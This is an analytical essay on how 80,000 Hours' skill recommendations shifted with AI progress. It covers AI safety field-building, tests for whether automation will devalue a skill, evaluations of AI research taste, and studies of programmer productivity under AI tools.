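Expertise relevant to a top problem is a catch-all for specialist knowledge, such as vaccinology, development economics and AI hardware. An expert on AI chips might advise a government on how to regulate them. It is hard to predict which specialism will matter. 80,000 Hours notes that anthropologists turned out to be vital during an Ebola epidemic because they understood how burial customs might spread the disease. The easiest first step is to ask people who work on a problem what knowledge they are missing.

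### Which skill does AI safety need most?

The 2024 series doesn't rank the skills by usefulness, for AI safety or for anything else, and tells readers to choose mainly by personal fit. That is reasonable for a general list. But the 2023 guide says that no approach is best for every problem and that people should look for what their problem needs most. Breast cancer, for instance, needs researchers more than it needs awareness campaigns. A similar judgement about AI safety would have helped readers who have already chosen that field.

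The individual pages do mention many shortages. They describe researchers as a "key bottleneck" and information security experts as "sorely needed", and say that organisations working on existential risks struggle to find people who know about both China and those risks. These claims could all be true, but they don't help anyone choose between these three skill sets.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours listed AI safety technical research, AI policy and operations among its "top-recommended" careers, and information security, software engineering and engineering among those it recommended "sometimes". This doesn't rank the skills themselves, because a programmer on a safety team belongs in the top group even though software engineering is in the lower one. The list does place security lower than Karnofsky would have.

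Karnofsky's 2023 list is closer to what readers need because it starts with the jobs and then identifies who could do them. The last column below adds the nearest skill sets from the 2024 series.

| Job | What Karnofsky thought it takes | Nearest skill sets |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and engineering | Technical ability, not necessarily in AI | Research; software and tech |
| Information security | Security expertise, or willingness to start in a junior job | Software and tech |
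| Other jobs at AI companies | Suits generalists, but has major pros and cons | Organisation-building |
| Government and think tanks | Suits generalists, but probably takes a long time to pay off | Policy and political skills |
| Political campaigns | Suits generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help | Policy and political skills |
| Forecasting | A strong record of predictions | Research |
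| Helping other people into useful jobs | Varied, and suits generalists | Organisation-building; communicating ideas |

Four of the seven rows suit generalists, which is encouraging for people who can't code. Karnofsky didn't rank the rows, and he expected the picture to change a lot from year to year.

More recent evidence suggests that AI safety is short of people who can run things. In a 2026 career review for 80,000 Hours, Aaron Gertler argues that field-building is badly neglected. Field-building means recruiting and training people for AI safety and creating the organisations and events that support them. It draws mainly on the organisation-building and communication skill sets.

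According to Gertler, the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 but only about 300 people for other roles. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

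The figures on fellows count people in training, and nobody knows the right ratio. The IAPS case is better evidence of what employers lack, but it is only one vacancy. Gertler also spoke to leaders across the field, who broadly agreed that good field-builders are very hard to hire and that many people in other roles should switch. Some of these leaders run field-building organisations, and 80,000 Hours does field-building too, so they may all be inclined to think their own work important.

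In a survey by Coefficient Giving, which funds more AI safety work than anyone else, several hundred people who work on AI safety explained how they had chosen their path. More than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors. That suggests field-building works, although the survey couldn't include people put off by a bad course or a pushy organiser. Coefficient Giving also didn't ask employers whom they wanted to hire.

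Gertler's main example of impact is BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and he says nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full time. He reasons that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but at 2% it would be about 20 careers, or roughly three per employee, which is still impressive.

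The figure of 1,000 is harder to accept because Gertler also puts the whole field at "over a thousand" people in 2025. Even if the field has grown since then, either a very large share of AI safety workers have taken a BlueDot course or the two counts define the field differently. The second seems much more likely.

AI safety may still need more good researchers. Gertler notes that some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Senior posts are especially hard to fill. The field has many early-career people but few experienced managers, so some researchers manage others when they would be more useful doing research. Someone who is about equally good at research and running things will probably face less competition in the latter, but someone who might become an exceptional researcher should still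 try research first.

Career capital is another reason for a beginner to hesitate about field-building. Gertler concedes that employers outside AI safety place relatively little value on field-building experience, and that people move into field-building from research or policy more easily than they move the other way. Its median pay is also lower than that of technical work. But it is easy to try part-time. MATS, now a leading fellowship for AI safety researchers, began as a side project run by Stanford students.

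## How advances in AI changed the recommended skills

The 2023 guide dealt with automation in a few paragraphs. 80,000 Hours thought four kinds of work would be hardest to automate: making decisions, building relationships, difficult physical tasks such as surgery, and anything that needs a top expert. It told readers to learn such skills and to get good at using AI. Automation had little effect on the skills it recommended, which still included software engineering.

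80,000 Hours already had reason to doubt forecasts of this kind. The 2013 paper Todd had cited to argue for flexibility also predicted that creative work would be among the hardest to automate. Ten years later, AI systems could produce hundreds of pictures in the style of Dalí crossed with Pollock almost instantly.

In 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. Its staff had come to think that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was still time to influence the laws and norms around it. They kept their old articles online but became much more reluctant to write new ones on other subjects. But they went ahead with the new edition of the career guide, which was nearly finished and had a publisher.

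One reader objected that no newer project could quickly replace a careers service that had spent 13 years earning the trust of people with different priorities. Staff replied that people who disagreed with them about AI would still find the old articles useful. That is fair for advice that ages slowly, which no longer includes advice about which skills to learn.

### Learning to code

In June 2025, Todd discussed the effects of AI on skills at length in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*. An updated version in the 2026 edition of the guide, *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, begins by acknowledging that 80,000 Hours had told many readers to learn to code ten years earlier. They did well, as the number of software developers in the United States grew from about 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024. 80,000 Hours now considers the question "much more ambiguous".

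Todd had already listed coding, applied maths and data science among the skills with an uncertain future. AI is best at coding, partly because training by trial and error works well when a computer can check each answer immediately, as it often can with a program.

But Todd thought the first month or two of learning to code might have become more valuable, because AI speeds up the learning and lets a beginner build more. He was less confident about spending years on it. So the case for learning to code may be stronger for a founder who only needs to understand what an AI system has written than for someone who hopes to write code for a living.

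A reader could easily miss this change, because in August 2026 80,000 Hours still had the software profile from the 2024 series online, describing these skills as in demand, with "great backup options".

### Why automation can make a skill more valuable

If a job consists of two tasks and a machine learns to do one of them, the skill behind that task loses value. But the product gets cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and making more of it takes more of the other task. People who are good at the other task then become the bottleneck, and employers will pay more for them.

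80,000 Hours' main example is the bank clerk. As cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, the number of clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became much cheaper to run, so banks opened enough new ones that total employment of clerks rose for two decades. The clerks spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Then online banking automated much more of the job, and employment fell.

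Pay can fall even as the number of jobs grows. When ride-sharing apps made it easier to become a taxi driver, the number of drivers tripled and their wages fell by about 20%.

The same rise and fall could happen to human work as a whole. The research group Epoch AI built an economic model of automation called GATE. In one scenario, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Average wages rise about tenfold until around 2037, because people are still needed for whatever hasn't been automated, and then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely, with everyone working on that 1%.

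The happier result depends on humans continuing to do the 1%, which Todd gave reasons to doubt. He noted that most people would prefer live musicians at a wedding but usually play a recording because it is much cheaper. The more a human bottleneck holds back the economy, the more money there is in removing it. An average wage also doesn't show what happens to people whose skill has just lost its value.

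In both scenarios, Todd advises learning the skills that will gain value next and being ready to move on. This only works for someone who can retrain faster than AI catches up, so 80,000 Hours now favours skills that are quick to learn relative to their value. It says eight years of medical school is a much riskier choice than it used to be.

### Four tests for a skill

80,000 Hours tells readers to look for skills that are valuable today and pass at least two of these tests:

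- **Hard to automate.** AI struggles with messy work that has no clear instructions and takes months or years to judge, such as building a company. A skill can also pass because the law or the customer insists on a person.
- **Needed to build or use AI.** This includes deciding which problems to give AI agents, checking what they produce, and constructing data centres.
- **Produces something people could use far more of.** Healthcare passes. Preparing tax returns fails, because people won't file more often if it gets cheaper.
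- **Hard for others to learn.** Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant fails, because plenty of people could start doing it quickly if wages rose.

Plumbing is hard to automate, but 80,000 Hours thinks it does poorly on the other three criteria. An electrician who specialises in data centres does better. Union electricians in Northern Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn $59.50 an hour, about 37% more than the national union average. Some of that gap may reflect the cost of living near Washington.

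The two-out-of-four rule is too generous if all four tests count equally. Translation passes two tests, because people would translate far more text if it cost almost nothing and because languages take years to master. Yet Todd listed it as an uncertain skill because AI is already good at it. A skill that is hard for other people to learn offers little protection if AI can already do it. Someone using the tests should probably require that a skill be hard to automate and pass at least one other test.

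### The 2026 lists

80,000 Hours' single most important piece of advice in the chapter is to learn to use AI for real work, which people can do in almost any job. It puts this among six abilities that help in every career, along with social skills and learning how to learn. It then lists four transferable skills that someone could build a career around:

- leadership and management
- operations
- policy and political skills
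- communications

A separate list covers specialist skills, in this order:

1. machine learning research and engineering
2. AI governance and strategy
3. cyber and information security
4. expertise in an emerging power, especially China
5. AI hardware

80,000 Hours doesn't call this order a ranking. It expects almost everyone to agree with its list of transferable skills, but says the specialist list "could look quite different" for someone with other views about which problems matter. Someone who cares most about factory farming, for example, would have little reason to study AI chips.

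The table compares these lists with the 2024 series.

| 2024 skill set | Where it went in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Policy and political skills | Transferable list |
| Organisation-building | Transferable list, split into management and operations |
| Communicating ideas | Transferable list |
| Research | No entry of its own, but part of machine learning and AI governance |
| Software and tech | No entry for general programming; machine learning and security are on the specialist list |
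| Experience with an emerging power | Specialist list |
| Engineering | A secondary list, "especially for pandemic prevention" |
| Expertise relevant to a top problem | AI hardware is on the specialist list; economics, synthetic biology and others are on the secondary list |

The new edition keeps most of the 2024 skills in some form. General programming has lost the most standing. *Which careers help the most people?*, another chapter of the new edition, still lists research as one of five main ways to help. 80,000 Hours still thinks that anyone who might be in the top quarter of researchers on a pressing problem should seriously consider research.

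80,000 Hours is doubtful about learning to code but puts machine learning engineering at the top of its list of specialist skills. It argues that making AI 1% more efficient is worth more as AI becomes more useful, so the parts of the work that still need people gain value even as AI takes over the rest. It also points to rapidly rising salaries. Because the work can also speed up the risks from AI, 80,000 Hours recommends using the skill for AI safety or to apply existing AI to social problems.

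The reasons for choosing a skill have changed more than the recommended skills have. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought the differences in usefulness between its skill sets were probably minor, so people should usually choose based on personal fit. If AI can make one skill much less valuable and another much more valuable within a few years, those differences are no longer minor. Fit still matters, partly because a skill that suits someone's unusual strengths is harder for others to copy.

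Some evidence suggests that employers want the transferable skills. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed more than 20 AI safety organisations, which most wanted operations staff, strong communications leads and research managers. The survey is unpublished, and the demand it measured may not last.

The harder problem is how a beginner learns to manage. People have usually started in junior office jobs, which 80,000 Hours thinks are among the easiest for AI to replace. It therefore considers the traditional start at a big consulting firm riskier than before. For the same reason, among start-ups it now favours those that apply AI to real problems. Todd also suggested managing a contractor or running a side project. These are sensible ways to practise, but a student who has managed one freelancer will still find it hard to compete with someone who has run a team for five years.

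### Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours expects it to become more valuable as AI gets better at solving scientific problems, because the choice of which problems to give AI will matter more. Todd wrote in a 2025 article that research taste was "among the hardest things to automate", because research is messy and it can take years to find out whether an idea was good.

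By October 2026, AI was better than human experts at part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 AI models and 24 experts the same eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so that programming ability would count for as little as possible. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human baseline. Their main measure was

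compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was ahead, but by an uncertain amount. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

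This is bad news for anyone planning to make a living by running efficient experiments towards a goal set by somebody else. It is less damaging to 80,000 Hours' broader prediction, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and gave each one a quick, reliable score, which real research rarely has. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, that drop could be chance, and the experts were never tested with the rule hidden.

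Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. They found none with a component missing from the published literature, and none of the experts' final submissions had one either. In 40 hours of computing, everyone mostly combined known methods. The best experts had the advantage of measuring how much results varied by chance and ignoring improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

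The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The comparison is therefore clean, but it doesn't measure how much a person adds when working with AI, which is what 80,000 Hours recommends.

The best evidence so far on how well AI can choose between problems is a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. AI safety researchers picked the better proposal from pairs of research proposals, and Anthropic measured how often AI models made the same choice. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Anthropic estimated that other human researchers would match them 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The researchers' choices may also be wrong, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have turned out well.

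So a future researcher should probably spend more effort on learning which questions matter and less on learning to run experiments efficiently. But it may be hard to learn which questions matter without running many experiments. The 60% score also came from just one model in August, when AI's skill at designing experiments was doubling every few months.

### What happened to programmers

The best evidence on coding comes from two studies of what programmers produce when they use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in.

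After ten months, the company's average active developer had gone from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and AI was writing about 90% of them. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. They cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, with most of the gain coming as people used it more. Most firms should expect a smaller gain, because this company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects. In code repositories started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

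Code review then became the bottleneck, much as 80,000 Hours' argument implies. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. If scarcity makes a skill more valuable, people who can judge code should have benefited.

But the company also started to automate code review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, although this wouldn't reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody understands. AI partly automated reviewing within months of making that skill scarce, whereas bank clerks had about two decades before online banking affected their jobs.

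In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The most advanced tools, which work on their own, raised coding activity by 180%. According to MIT Sloan, though, developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to do other parts of the work, and these hold everything up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. A standard formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25 shows how strong the limit is. If AI's contribution (A) and people's (H) start out equally important, then

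output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the contributions of AI and people both start at 1, and AI's rises by 180%, to 2.8, while people's stays the same, output rises by about 24%. If AI's contribution becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. The equal starting weights are an assumption, but with any similar weights, more AI soon stops helping unless people also get more done. This supports 80,000 Hours' advice to learn skills that complement AI, such as deciding what to build and getting it to users.

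Neither study measured pay or hiring, so they don't show what a programmer's skill is now worth. In its 2026 chapter, 80,000 Hours saw signs that companies were hiring fewer of the most junior engineers, while senior employment and average wages were up. Todd had thought higher interest rates explained most of the earlier slowdown in hiring.

The least encouraging finding for programmers comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces but no increase in total use. Todd had suggested that cheaper software might lead people to want much more of it, as cheaper bank branches led to more branches. App stores leave out the software that companies write for themselves, and new products may need time to find users. But if people don't use more software as it gets cheaper, programmers can't count on the long rise in employment that bank clerks had.
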